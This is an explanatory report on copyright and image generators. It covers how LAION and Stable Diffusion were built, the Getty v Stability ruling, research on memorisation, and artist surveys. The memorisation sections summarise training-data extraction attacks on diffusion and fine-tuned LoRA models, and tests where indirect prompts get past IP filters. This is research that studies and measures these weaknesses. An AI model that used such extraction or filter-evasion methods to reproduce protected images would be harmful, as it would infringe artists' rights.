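# Copyright disputes over training image generators, and how artists' views have shaped the rules in different countries

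## How do image generators use artists' pictures, and which steps does copyright cover?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, or prompt, into a new picture. One of the best known is Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI and university researchers in Munich released in August 2022. The training data for these programs are enormous collections of captioned pictures, most of which developers copied from the web without asking the people who made them. Illustrators, photographers, picture agencies and film studios have sued over this. Governments disagree about whether developers should have to ask permission, pay, or only respect objections.

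People often confuse two questions in these disputes. One is whether a developer may lawfully train a model on somebody's picture, and the other is whether anyone owns the picture the model generates. Answering the first does not settle the second. Most of the lawsuits concern training, where the argument starts with copying.

Copyright gives the maker of an original picture exclusive rights over certain acts, which nobody else may perform without permission unless the law makes an exception. The reproduction right covers making copies, and the adaptation right covers reworked versions, which US law calls derivative works. Distribution means passing copies on to the public, and communication to the public includes showing a work online (US law speaks of public display and performance). None of these rights covers looking at a picture and learning from it. To determine whether a generator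 infringes, a lawyer therefore has to identify the copies, who made them and where.

In this imagined example, an illustrator in Bristol paints a red fox asleep in a cracked teacup and puts the picture on her website. The example follows the route that pictures took into the first Stable Diffusion, because a trial in London put much of that route on record. Most large developers publish far less about their data.

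### From the website to a dataset

The illustrator's web page gives browsers the address of the image file. Often it also includes alt-text, a short description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind visitors. Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has archived the web since 2008, visits the page and stores a record of it, including any text she wrote. The relevant files contain the address of the fox picture but not the picture itself.

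LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, compiles open datasets for AI research. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described in *LAION-5B* how they built the largest. They searched Common Crawl's files for image addresses that came with alt-text, then downloaded the pictures using roughly 300 rented cloud machines in parallel. They removed tiny files and very short captions. They then used OpenAI's CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to rate each remaining pair, and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. The scoring step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

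LAION published a list that links to pictures but doesn't contain them. The entry for the fox picture would give its web address, caption, height and width, CLIP score, and two more scores that estimate whether it is pornographic and whether it has a watermark.

That has led some people to conclude that LAION never copied anything. One professor made this argument to the U.S. Copyright Office, whose *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines each stage of development. The Office, which advises Congress but does not bind the courts, replied by citing LAION's statement that it had downloaded the images and "subsequently discarded" them. In the Office's view, deleting a copy later does not change the infringement analysis. LAION therefore did copy the fox image, though it kept the copy only briefly, and the reproduction right covers that step. Schuhmann and colleagues' account of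 the process gives the number and speed of the cloud machines but not their location, so it is harder to say in which country the copy was made. A German photographer has challenged this kind of copying in a case against LAION in the Hamburg courts.

LAION has issued several versions. An earlier one, *LAION-400M* (2021), came with a tool for bulk-downloading the listed pictures. After researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the organisation released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Schuhmann and colleagues had "strongly" recommended LAION-5B for academic research only, but within months Stability's commercial service was offering a model trained on it.

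### Download and training

Developers cannot train a model on a list of links, so they have to download the pictures again, a step engineers call materialisation. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the judge in the London trial, Joanna Smith (2025), recorded Stability's account that training involved downloading each image, storing it on Amazon's servers, and then making temporary copies in the memory of graphics processors. Two researchers from Munich had access over the internet to these machines, which were outside the United Kingdom. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, says the training took place "likely in the US".

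The copy stored when pictures are collected for a training dataset is the clearest reproduction in the process. Few respondents to the Copyright Office's questions disputed that collecting data engages the reproduction right, and the dispute is over whether a defence excuses it. Cropping or otherwise altering pictures for the dataset may also engage the adaptation right.

The picture of the fox then becomes a grid of numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion, in which a network called the encoder compresses the picture. With a reduction factor of 8, one of the settings tested, an image 512 pixels square becomes a 64 by 64 grid with a few numbers in each cell. A matching decoder can turn the grid back into something very close to the original. Making the grid probably still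 counts as copying, even though the grid looks nothing like a fox. The Copyright Office counts conversion to another format as copying, and it points out that a JPEG file also stores a picture as a set of coefficients.

Training proper works by spoiling the picture and having a second network guess the damage. The program picks a noise level at random and mixes that much random noise into the grid. It hands the network the noisy grid, the noise level and the caption, and the network predicts the noise that went in. The program compares this guess with the true noise, then shifts the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output, random at the start) a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training searches for the weights θ that make this quantity small:

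$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the grid at noise level t, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the network's guess of that noise. The 𝔼 stands for an average over many pictures, captions and noise levels. When there is little noise, the fox is still visible and the network only has to clean it up, but when there is a lot, almost nothing of the fox remains and the caption becomes the main clue. After training on enough pictures, the weights work for foxes, teacups and watercolour in general.

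Under US law, the copies in the processors' memory count only if they last for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court held that software loaded into a computer's memory met this test because a technician could look at it there. Another held that a video buffer did not, because it kept each fragment for no more than 1.2 seconds. Training copies could pass or fail this test, depending on the hardware and software. This may matter little in practice, since the developer has already put a lasting copy on a disk.

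European law seems to be heading the same way on whether training involves copying. Szpunar (2026) argues in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training a language model on protected works involves acts of reproduction. Advocates general advise the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has yet to rule in this case. The case concerns a chatbot and news articles, but pictures are copied in much the same way before training.

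### Release, prompt and output

On 22 August 2022, the weights of Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download from the public site Hugging Face. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated the file at about 4 gigabytes, compared with some 80,000 gigabytes of images in the English part of LAION-5B. The upload engages the illustrator's rights only if the weights still contain her fox in some form. If they do, uploading them reproduces and distributes her work, and someone who had no part in the training may infringe by copying the file. The Copyright Office would look for substantial protected expression that the model has memorised. Smith found that the model does not store its training data. How far either position holds is disputed.

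A user in Madrid who types a prompt may be running the downloaded model on her own computer, so that everything happens in Spain, or using a website such as Stability's DreamStudio, whose servers are elsewhere. Either way, the process starts from a grid of random noise. In each round, the network predicts the noise in the grid, guided by the prompt, and the program removes some of it. The models that Rombach and colleagues discuss take anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand rounds. The decoder then turns the result into a picture. The program does not look anything up in the training data.

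Most earlier steps involve a copy of the illustrator's fox, whether or not anybody sees it, but the output engages her rights only if it resembles her picture closely enough. A near replica probably infringes the reproduction right, and the adaptation right too if it reworks the original. Showing it to others involves the right of public display or, in Europe, the right of communication to the public, which *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) connects especially with generators offered through public interfaces. It is less clear who is responsible. In London, Stability argued that users were responsible for outputs that bore the watermark of the picture agency Getty Images.

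### Style and expression

Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but not the artist's general style or the idea of the picture.

Suppose the illustrator always works in faded blues with a loose ink outline, and the generator gives the user in Madrid two pictures. The first shows a heron standing in a river at dusk, in the same blues and with the same loose outline. A friend of the illustrator might mistake it for hers, but it shares only her style and takes nothing from any one painting. The second shows a red fox curled nose to tail in a teacup, seen from above, with a crack running down from the rim. The cup is green where hers was white, and no brushstroke matches. But the picture repeats the pose, the viewpoint, the crack and the way the fox fills the cup, which are the choices that distinguish her painting. Under US law, a picture with significant variations still counts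 as a copy if it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original, so the fox picture could infringe her copyright, although the heron picture does not. Another artist remains free to paint a fox in a cup her own way. The law sets no sharp boundary between borrowing a style and copying a painting, and courts decide picture by picture.

Many artists object above all to imitation of their style, but the heron gives them no claim. Any claim they have would rest on the copies the developer made for training. Developers use the same distinction to defend training. Adobe told the Copyright Office that training draws only on the unprotected ideas, concepts and styles in a dataset, so the copying has a legitimate purpose. The Graphic Artists Guild answered that the results mimic the training pictures and compete with them. Both descriptions can be true of the heron, which is a big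 reason the law on training has been so hard to settle.

Some developers have restricted the imitation of artists' styles more than copyright requires. According to an account that the Copyright Office cites, OpenAI appears to have instructed ChatGPT not to use its image generator to imitate the style of any artist whose latest work was made after 1912.

### Why the place of training matters

The illustrator has a separate copyright in each country that protects her work, and each country's law governs what people do with the work there. When a computer in Virginia copies her picture of the fox, she can bring a claim, but under American law and subject to American defences, even though she lives in Bristol.

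In the London case, Getty accused Stability of taking millions of its photographs, and Stability accepted that "at least some" images from Getty's websites had been used in training. Although Stability was an English company being sued in an English court, Getty dropped its claim over training before the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Lawyers had hoped the case would settle whether training infringes British copyright, but the law firm Wiggin (2025) observed that it did not. Getty still argued that the finished model was itself an unlawful import, but it lost that argument and has appealed.

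A developer can to some extent choose which country's law applies to training by choosing where to locate its data centre. Qualcomm, for example, warned the Copyright Office that American rules stricter or less certain than those elsewhere would give developers an incentive to move abroad. A legislature can counter this by setting conditions on the sale of the product, wherever the training happened. The European Union has tried this in its AI Act. The Copyright Office reads the Act as requiring companies that deploy their systems in Europe to comply with European rules on training.

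It is unsettled whether copyright itself can reach that far. Szpunar's opinion discusses training outside the Union, but he advised the judges not to answer any of the questions about training in this case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), one reason was that nobody had shown that the claimant's articles were in the training data.

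### The kinds of rule a country can choose

If training makes copies, a country has to decide which of them to allow. Several have done so through rules on text and data mining. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) defines this as the use of automated techniques to analyse text and data for patterns, trends and other useful information. Legislators wrote most of these rules before image generators existed, with search tools and scientific research in mind, so it is not always clear how the wording applies to image generators.

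Under the strictest rule, a developer needs a licence from the illustrator, or from whoever holds her rights, before it copies her picture of the fox for training. A country with this rule may still allow some data mining. Britain, for example, allows it for non-commercial research by people who already have lawful access to the work, but that exception doesn't cover a company selling a generator.

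Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that let anyone, including businesses, copy works for computational analysis. An illustrator's objection alone does not prevent this copying. Both countries attach conditions, however. Singapore, for example, requires lawful access to the works.

An exception with an opt-out gives the same freedom to copy unless the rightholder has objected in a recognised form. The main example is the European Union's Article 4 exception, which the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) summarises in these terms. For work on the open web, the objection may have to be machine-readable, so an illustrator who wants to opt out has to know about the rule and post her objection before the copying starts.

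Under compulsory payment, or a compulsory licence, the developer may train on the illustrator's fox even if the illustrator objects, but must pay a fee. A statute or a public body sets the fee, and a collecting organisation usually distributes it.

United States copyright law has no specific exception for training. If an artist sues a developer there, the developer can plead fair use. The developer has to prove this defence, and courts decide it case by case on four statutory factors. The Copyright Office expects some training to qualify and some not, so neither side can be sure of the outcome until a judge has ruled.

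Even a broad exception for training may not cover the output. The European exception covers "reproductions and extractions" for text and data mining, and the British one covers copies made for analysis. Neither would excuse a generator that gave a user a copy of an illustrator's picture.

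## Does a trained image model contain copies of the pictures?

An exception for training may excuse the copies a developer makes while building a model, but it does not necessarily cover the finished model. If the weights hold a copy of the illustrator's fox, sharing or importing the model file may infringe her rights, even if all the training happened abroad. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that under US law, copying such a file would infringe unless fair use excused the copying, even if no user ever asked for the fox. If the weights hold only information that could help to produce the fox, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

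Courts have answered this differently. A London court rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics. No US court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. A ruling that models are copies "could be dramatic for the AI industry", according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

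People on both sides tend to confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model can closely reproduce particular training pictures. Engineers call this memorisation, and experiments can test for it. The second is a much bigger claim, which artists alleged in the American case *Andersen v. Stability AI*, that a model stores all its training pictures in compressed form. The third is that a model can imitate an artist's style. For example, it can paint a heron in an illustrator's faded blues without being able to reproduce any of her pictures.

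### Getting training pictures back out

Most later work builds on an experiment by Carlini and colleagues (2023), described in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They tried to recover training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data was public. They expected the model to memorise pictures that occur many times in the data, such as a publicity photograph used by hundreds of websites. Comparing all 160 million pictures pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers and treated pictures with very similar lists as near-duplicates. They then picked the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from each one's caption, using different starting noise each time, for a total of 175 million images.

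Different noise normally leads to different pictures. When at least 10 of the 500 images for a caption came out nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared the result with the training picture. Their measure was the distance

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where a and b are the two pictures, a_i and b_i are their values at the same point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of values. They counted a match at 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it by about 0.02.

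Ninety-four pictures met this test, and a visual check of the 1,000 most likely candidates brought the total to 109. One was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. Given only her name as a prompt, the model produced a nearly identical photograph, at a distance of 0.031.

The researchers recovered 109 of the 350,000 pictures they selected, or about one in 3,200. This rate can't be applied to the whole training set, where it would imply some 50,000 memorised pictures, because the researchers deliberately selected the pictures most likely to be memorised. Most of those they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the data. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures instead, they recovered none. The true number among the selected pictures could be higher than 109, because the method would miss a picture that the model reproduces in only nine of 500 attempts, or only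 in response to a different caption.

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied how often generated images contain copied material when nobody is looking for particular pictures. They took 9,000 random captions from a subset of 12 million training pictures, generated an image for each, and searched the subset for the closest match. They looked for any object, in the foreground or background, that was identical to one in a training picture apart from minor changes. An image showing a new painting above a sofa copied from a shop's photograph would therefore count.

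About 170 generated images, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on a copy-detection program's similarity scale, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying above that score. Strangely, no generated image matched the picture whose caption had prompted it.

The two results don't conflict, because the 1.88% is a share of generated images and the one in 3,200 is a share of selected training pictures. The 1.88% also doesn't mean that the model had memorised that share of its training data, since a few much-repeated pictures could account for many of the matches. Somepalli and colleagues think their figure is too low, because they searched less than 0.6% of the training data. It could also be too high for everyday use, because captions from the training data often contain phrases that the model links to one picture. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa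 about 20% of the time.

Neither experiment supports the claim that the model stores every training picture. Stable Diffusion's file is 4 gigabytes, and the model was trained on more than 2 billion pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, enough for two letters of plain text, while even a thumbnail usually needs thousands of bytes. But two bytes is an average, and a model may use more of its capacity on some pictures than on others. A thousand pictures at 100 kilobytes each would fill 2.5% of the file. It is therefore very hard to believe that the file holds all the pictures, but it could hold some of them.

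### What makes a model memorise a picture

A model is much more likely to copy a picture that is repeated in its training data. The closest matches Somepalli and colleagues found had an average of 34.1 duplicates in the subset, against 11.6 for a random picture. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports a more controlled test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. The researchers repeated 64 of the pictures between 2 and 800 times each and trained a model on the result. Of 50,000 images the model generated, 16,605 were copies of those 64 pictures.

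A small training set has a similar effect, because the model sees each picture so often. In Somepalli and colleagues' tests, a model trained on 300 celebrity portraits copied them blatantly, while one trained on the full set of 30,000 produced faces that were similar but not identical. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, varied the number of pictures, from 10 to 100,000, and the model size. The models gradually shifted from memorising pictures to generating new ones as the training set grew, but bigger models could memorise bigger sets.

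*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that the training time needed before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the number of pictures. Large-scale training would normally stop long before that point, which the paper concludes is largely why practical models do not memorise. That seems right for a typical picture, but the portrait of Lotz shows that there are exceptions, since the model trains 100 times as often on a picture that occurs 100 times in the data.

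Size may also affect how much commercial models copy. Nasr and colleagues also tested Google's Imagen, which had 2 billion weights to Stable Diffusion's 890 million, and recovered 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training pictures. This 2.3% isn't directly comparable with the Stable Diffusion figure, because Stable Diffusion was tested on its 350,000 most-duplicated pictures, a less extreme selection. In a better comparison, using the most unusual pictures, Imagen reproduced three of 500, each of which occurred only once in its data, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen had also trained for longer on a smaller dataset, so size may not fully explain the difference.

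The problem extends beyond diffusion models. Some newer generators are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) recovered 698 training pictures from one large model by giving it the beginning of each picture and letting it finish the rest. This is an easier test than supplying a caption, because the model already has part of the picture.

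Developers can remove duplicates before training, but *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) still found near-copies in systems whose developers had done so. Many were what Webster calls template verbatims, in which the system reproduces most of a training picture but changes one region. Online shops produce nearly identical pictures in bulk by pasting thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a person in a T-shirt. The files all differ, so software that looks for duplicates can miss them.

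Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, showed that users can trigger this copying by accident. They tried 108 ordinary product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of them reproduced at least one recognisable template. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. The same phrases also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, but less well, often reproducing only a pose or a distorted version of the photograph. The researchers give examples but no rate for these newer models, so it is hard to say how far the problem has shrunk.

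### Models tuned on one artist

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of pictures, such as one artist's portfolio. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small extra file, which people can share online. Training on a portfolio of a few dozen pictures comes close to the conditions under which small experimental models copy their training pictures.

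*Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) compares four ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2. With 10 training pictures, all four tended to memorise them. With 50, LoRA copied less, while two heavier methods still struggled to produce anything new. The pictures were of cells, and results might differ for an artist's more varied work. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that LoRA memorised more when its extra file was given greater capacity.

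Sharing such a file can expose the pictures used to tune it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack in which somebody downloads the tuned model and the original and uses both to reconstruct the tuning pictures. The illustrator in Bristol would therefore have a better chance of finding her fox in a file that a fan had tuned on 20 of her paintings than in Stable Diffusion itself.

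### Filters

Companies that run generators as online services can refuse a prompt or block a finished image. Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about fictional characters, celebrities and company logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). The three models they ran on their own machines refused nothing. Stability's services refused about 1% of prompts and Amazon's Titan about 50%. Most models produced a recognisable version of the subject for 30–45% of the prompts. Prompts that described a subject without naming it still did so 27–28% of the time on average.

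These rates are rough, because a program judged the images and was right only 67.7% of the time when checked against human labels. They also measure more than memorisation, since a new drawing of Wonder Woman counts. For the question of copies, the main limitation of a filter is that it doesn't change the weights, so if the model contained the fox before, it still does.

### The case for calling the weights a copy

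US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, either directly or with a machine. The definition doesn't require the work to be stored in a readable form. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" contains no information about the lighting, pose or framing of a particular photograph, so when the model returns all of these, they must have come from its weights. Researchers can narrow down where in the model this information is stored. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports that, in autoregressive models, altering the small units that memorised the most greatly reduced the number of recoverable pictures and barely affected the quality of other images.

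Two scholars of AI and law, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, conclude that a model is, in the copyright sense, a copy of whatever it has memorised. The U.S. Copyright Office takes a similar view of memorised expression, although Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cites no case in support. This argument covers only memorised works, so it does not help the illustrator if her fox is one of the many pictures the model cannot reproduce.

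### The case against

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reply that information about a work is not the same as a copy of it. An encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to holds all the information in a book, they argue, but arguably isn't a copy of the book. Scientists can use a brain scan to partly reconstruct what somebody saw, but nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture. Ordinary software opens a PDF or an MP3 the same way every time, whereas extracting a picture from a model is unreliable and depends on what the attacker already knows, such as the original caption. Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role. In a case about remote video recorders, a US appeals court held that the subscribers who chose the programmes made the recordings, not the company whose system carried out their commands.

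The encryption comparison is more convincing when a researcher has to supply half of the picture or search through millions of attempts. It is weaker for the portrait of Lotz, because recovering it took only a name and the ordinary generator, which are not much like a missing key. The T-shirt prompts needed no knowledge of the training data. Roi Livni co-wrote both the T-shirt study and the paper with Haviv.

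Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Their experiments concern language models, and Lemley formerly represented defendants in *Andersen*.) Courts would have to apply the test to each picture separately. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably count as containing a copy of the portrait of Lotz, but probably not of a fox picture that appeared on one website. The test could be difficult to apply. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out that there is no way to get a list of what a model has memorised, so an artist who fails to extract a picture may just not have found the right prompt.

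### Characters

Famous characters complicate this argument. Super Mario may appear in thousands of training pictures, and a generator can draw him in a new pose without closely reproducing any of them. Nasr and colleagues' test would find no memorisation in that case. Yet copyright can protect a distinctive character across different poses and scenes, so the drawing may still infringe. Those who call the weights a copy can say that the model has fixed Mario's design, even if it has fixed no single picture of him. Haviv and colleagues instead conclude that memorisation is a poor test of infringement and that courts should look at outputs.

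Leaving the studios' own pictures out of the training data may not stop a model from producing their characters. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, prompted CommonCanvas, a model trained on openly licensed pictures, and got a recognisable SpongeBob. They say the training data contained no images of the character. That is difficult to guarantee, because a photographer can put an open licence on a snapshot of somebody in a SpongeBob costume. If the model did learn the character from such snapshots, the character's owner would struggle to show that the weights contain any of its own pictures.

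All of this is more likely when the subject is famous. Hoag and colleagues found that models produced recognisable versions of better-known subjects about 1.7 times as often as of lesser-known ones. The owners of Mario and SpongeBob can therefore expect to find their characters in many generators, while an illustrator whose fox appeared once, on her own website, will probably find nothing she can use as evidence in court.

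## What do visual artists want from AI developers and lawmakers?

Artists who cannot show that a model contains their pictures may still object to how the developer built it, or to what it does to their trade. Campaigners often sum up their demands as consent, credit and compensation. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to 2017, when Monica Boța-Moisin used it about the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. In surveys, visual artists also ask for disclosure of training data, labels on generated pictures, protection of style, and limits on competition from generated work.

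An illustrator in Bristol might want a developer to ask before copying her drawing of a fox, to name her as a source, or to pay her. With a public list of training data, she could check whether the drawing was used, and with labels, her customers could see which pictures came from a generator. She might want a right over her style, such as its faded blues and loose outlines, which copyright does not give her. She might also want the law to limit how many commissions she can lose to cheap generated pictures, whatever the developer trained on.

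A law can meet one of artists' demands and fail another. Compulsory payment would give an artist a fee but no power to refuse the use of her work. With an opt-out she can refuse, but she is paid nothing if she stays in. Under a disclosure rule, she would learn that a developer had copied her work, but the rule would not prevent the copying. Labels on AI-generated images do not affect training. Even if developers needed a licence, she could still face competition, because a developer could license enough pictures from other people to build a model that produces images of the same subjects.

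### How the surveys reached artists

Most of the evidence on what artists want comes from online surveys, usually by organisations that represent them. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It reports on 459 complete answers collected between March and September 2023. The first respondents came through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, emails to artists' groups and the researchers' own contacts, and the rest came from a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Anyone over 18 who identified as an artist could take part, and the sample resembled the American arts workforce in age, gender and ethnicity.

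DACS, a British society that collects royalties for artists, ran its survey at the end of 2023. DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in safeguards* (2024) reports that the society sent the questions to its mailing list and posted them on social media, and that 94.2% of the 1,000 respondents were artists. The others were artists' representatives or beneficiaries. *AI and Artists* (2024), by Selhi, the society's head of policy, adds that 85% of the artists had practised for more than ten years.

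That same winter, the consultancy Goldmedia surveyed 3,072 artists in Germany, including painters, sculptors and art photographers. Invitations went mainly to members of VG Bild-Kunst, the German collecting society for visual artists, with further appeals to take part in a foundation's mailing lists and an artists' association's newsletter (*KI und bildende Kunst*, 2024).

The Japanese surveys are much larger. Arts Workers Japan surveyed 26,891 people (Otaku USA) in May 2023, including illustrators, photographers and writers. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 93.8% worried about copyright infringement and 58.5% about losing their jobs. These results show how widespread the worry was among respondents, but not which rule would relieve it. A later survey by the Freelance League of Japan, published in January 2026, did ask about rules. Amber V reported in *89% of Japanese artists consider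 generative AI "a serious threat" to their livelihood* that 54.2% of its 24,991 respondents were illustrators.

Also in January 2026, Britain's Association of Photographers released a survey of its members. About 600 of an estimated 3,000 replied, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

The table compares the answers on four of the demands. The organisations asked different questions, so the wording matters as much as the percentage. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

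| Survey | Permission | Payment | Disclosure of training data | Labels on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovato and colleagues, mostly about the US, 2023 | – | 37% chose some form of payment as fair | 80% | – |
| DACS, UK, 2023 | 95% said developers should ask first | 94% | – | – |
| Goldmedia, Germany, 2023–24 | 87% wanted explicit consent | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| Freelance League of Japan, published 2026 | 62% wanted prior permission, another 27% a ban in principle | 33% rejected every revenue-sharing option | 93% | – |
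| Association of Photographers, UK, 2026 | 85% wanted opt-in as the default | 98% wanted payment for past use | 100% | 96% |

The DACS figures come from Copyright Agency's *UK artists want better regulation of AI* (2024).

### Permission and payment

In every survey that covered disclosure, a large majority wanted it. Disclosure is also the easiest demand for an artist to support, since it doesn't commit her to allowing or refusing anything. Lovato and colleagues asked whether developers should have to "disclose in detail what art and images they use", and 48% strongly agreed.

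Nearly as many artists want developers to ask permission, and fear of harm only partly explains why. In the DACS survey, 74% of respondents worried about developers training on their work, but 95% thought developers should ask first. So at least a fifth of them wanted developers to ask even though they weren't worried.

Artists disagree about payment more than campaign slogans suggest. Lovato and colleagues asked artists which of several arrangements would be fair, and about half the answers involved no payment to the artist. The most popular, at 22.8%, was that the respondent did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 17.6% would donate their work for training. Only 11.8% chose a flat fee and 11.0% a share of the developer's profits. The choices on offer probably explain much of the gap between these results and the 94% in the DACS survey, since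 few people would say no if asked simply whether they should be paid. Lovato and colleagues also accepted anyone who identified as an artist, and someone who paints at weekends needs the money less than a commercial photographer does.

The two British surveys produced different results on licensing. In the DACS survey, 84% said they would join a scheme that paid them when developers trained on their work. Two years later, 89.9% of the photographers had no interest in licensing their pictures for machine learning. Opinion may have hardened in between, and Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work to generative AI* reports that refusals rose 5.8% in a year. An artist could also honestly give both answers, because she might prefer to keep her work out of training but want a royalty if developers use it anyway.

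Similarly, nearly all the photographers wanted compensation for the work companies had already taken, but most did not want to sell them more. A compulsory licence would pay them for past use but would not let them refuse future use.

Opt-outs do badly with these artists, partly for practical reasons. Videomaker reports that 86.8% of the photographers thought it unfeasible to opt out all their works in every place they appear. A photographer may control her own website but not those of clients who have published her pictures. Selhi wants developers to respect opt-outs but says they cannot replace licensing. In Japan, the 62% who wanted prior permission and the 27% who wanted a ban add up to 88% who would reject an opt-out, although the two groups would part company if a developer offered to ask. (Most respondents to a British consultation rejected an opt-out too, according to the UK government's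 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.)

### What artists mean by consent and credit

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers, seven artists or designers and the rest writers and programmers. Almost all wanted employers, publishers or developers to ask before training on their work. Several saw problems with asking only once. One programmer was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant once the tools could threaten future jobs. On that view, permission should expire, or the developer should have to ask again for each new model.

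Consent to training also gives an artist no control over what people do with the model. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a set of interviews with queer artists, one participant compared training without permission to tracing another fan artist's drawing, and training with permission to using a base offered for reuse. Another agreed that permission would make a generator "a lot more ethical", but feared that people would use it to make sexual or demeaning pictures of others. Artists would need to set conditions on how the model is used to address that concern, and a yes-or-no system doesn't let them.

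In the DACS survey, 93% of respondents wanted credit, but some people don't. A product designer in France told Kyi and colleagues about feeling angry at the thought of a far-right group generating images from the designer's work. Others thought they were too little known for credit to matter, or that the credit belonged to their employer. A list of training data that named each artist would give a kind of credit, but someone looking at a generated image wouldn't see whose work the model had learned from.

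### Style and competition

DJS Research reports that 69% of the DACS respondents worried about AI mimicking their style. Lovato and colleagues asked artists who should own a picture if somebody used a generator to make it recognisably in the artist's style. Some 41% agreed that the artist should, 39% that the user should and 27% that the developer should. These were separate questions, so people could agree to more than one. Fewer than half of the artists therefore supported a right to own imitations of their style in 2023. A right to stop the imitation or share in the profit might have had more support.

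Many artists also worry about competition. Among the German artists, 74% feared a flood of AI works and 55% expected more competitive pressure. In October 2025, The Art Newspaper (2025) quoted Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers, as saying that generators "now compete directly" with photographers' and other visual artists' livelihoods. The surveys contain much less about what artists want governments to do about it. One indirect measure would be weaker copyright protection for generated pictures. Videomaker reports that 70.5% of the photographers thought AI outputs should not have the same protection as work by people. Only 1.3% of Lovato and colleagues' respondents chose taxing those who profit from AI art.

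Good training practices would not remove this worry. A generator trained only on licensed pictures could still undercut illustrators, perhaps more easily, because clients who had been nervous about copyright would have one less reason to hire one.

### Artists who use generators or accept training

Artists disagree about AI. In a survey by Lovato and colleagues, nearly 45% of respondents called AI art models a positive development, and 22% called them both a positive development and a threat to art workers. Respondents who had used the models were less likely to see them as a threat and more likely to think that the user should own the output. The survey cannot show whether using the models changes people's opinions or whether people who already like them are more likely to try them.

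In Germany, 42% of respondents had used AI in making art, including for retouching and finding ideas. Only 39% of these users, about one in six respondents, had generated entirely new pictures. Even so, 43% of all respondents thought AI would produce new forms of art. About a third of the artists in DACS's *AI & Artists* used AI in their practice or for related tasks. Selhi reports that some were optimistic about AI and that many saw their own lack of skills as a barrier.

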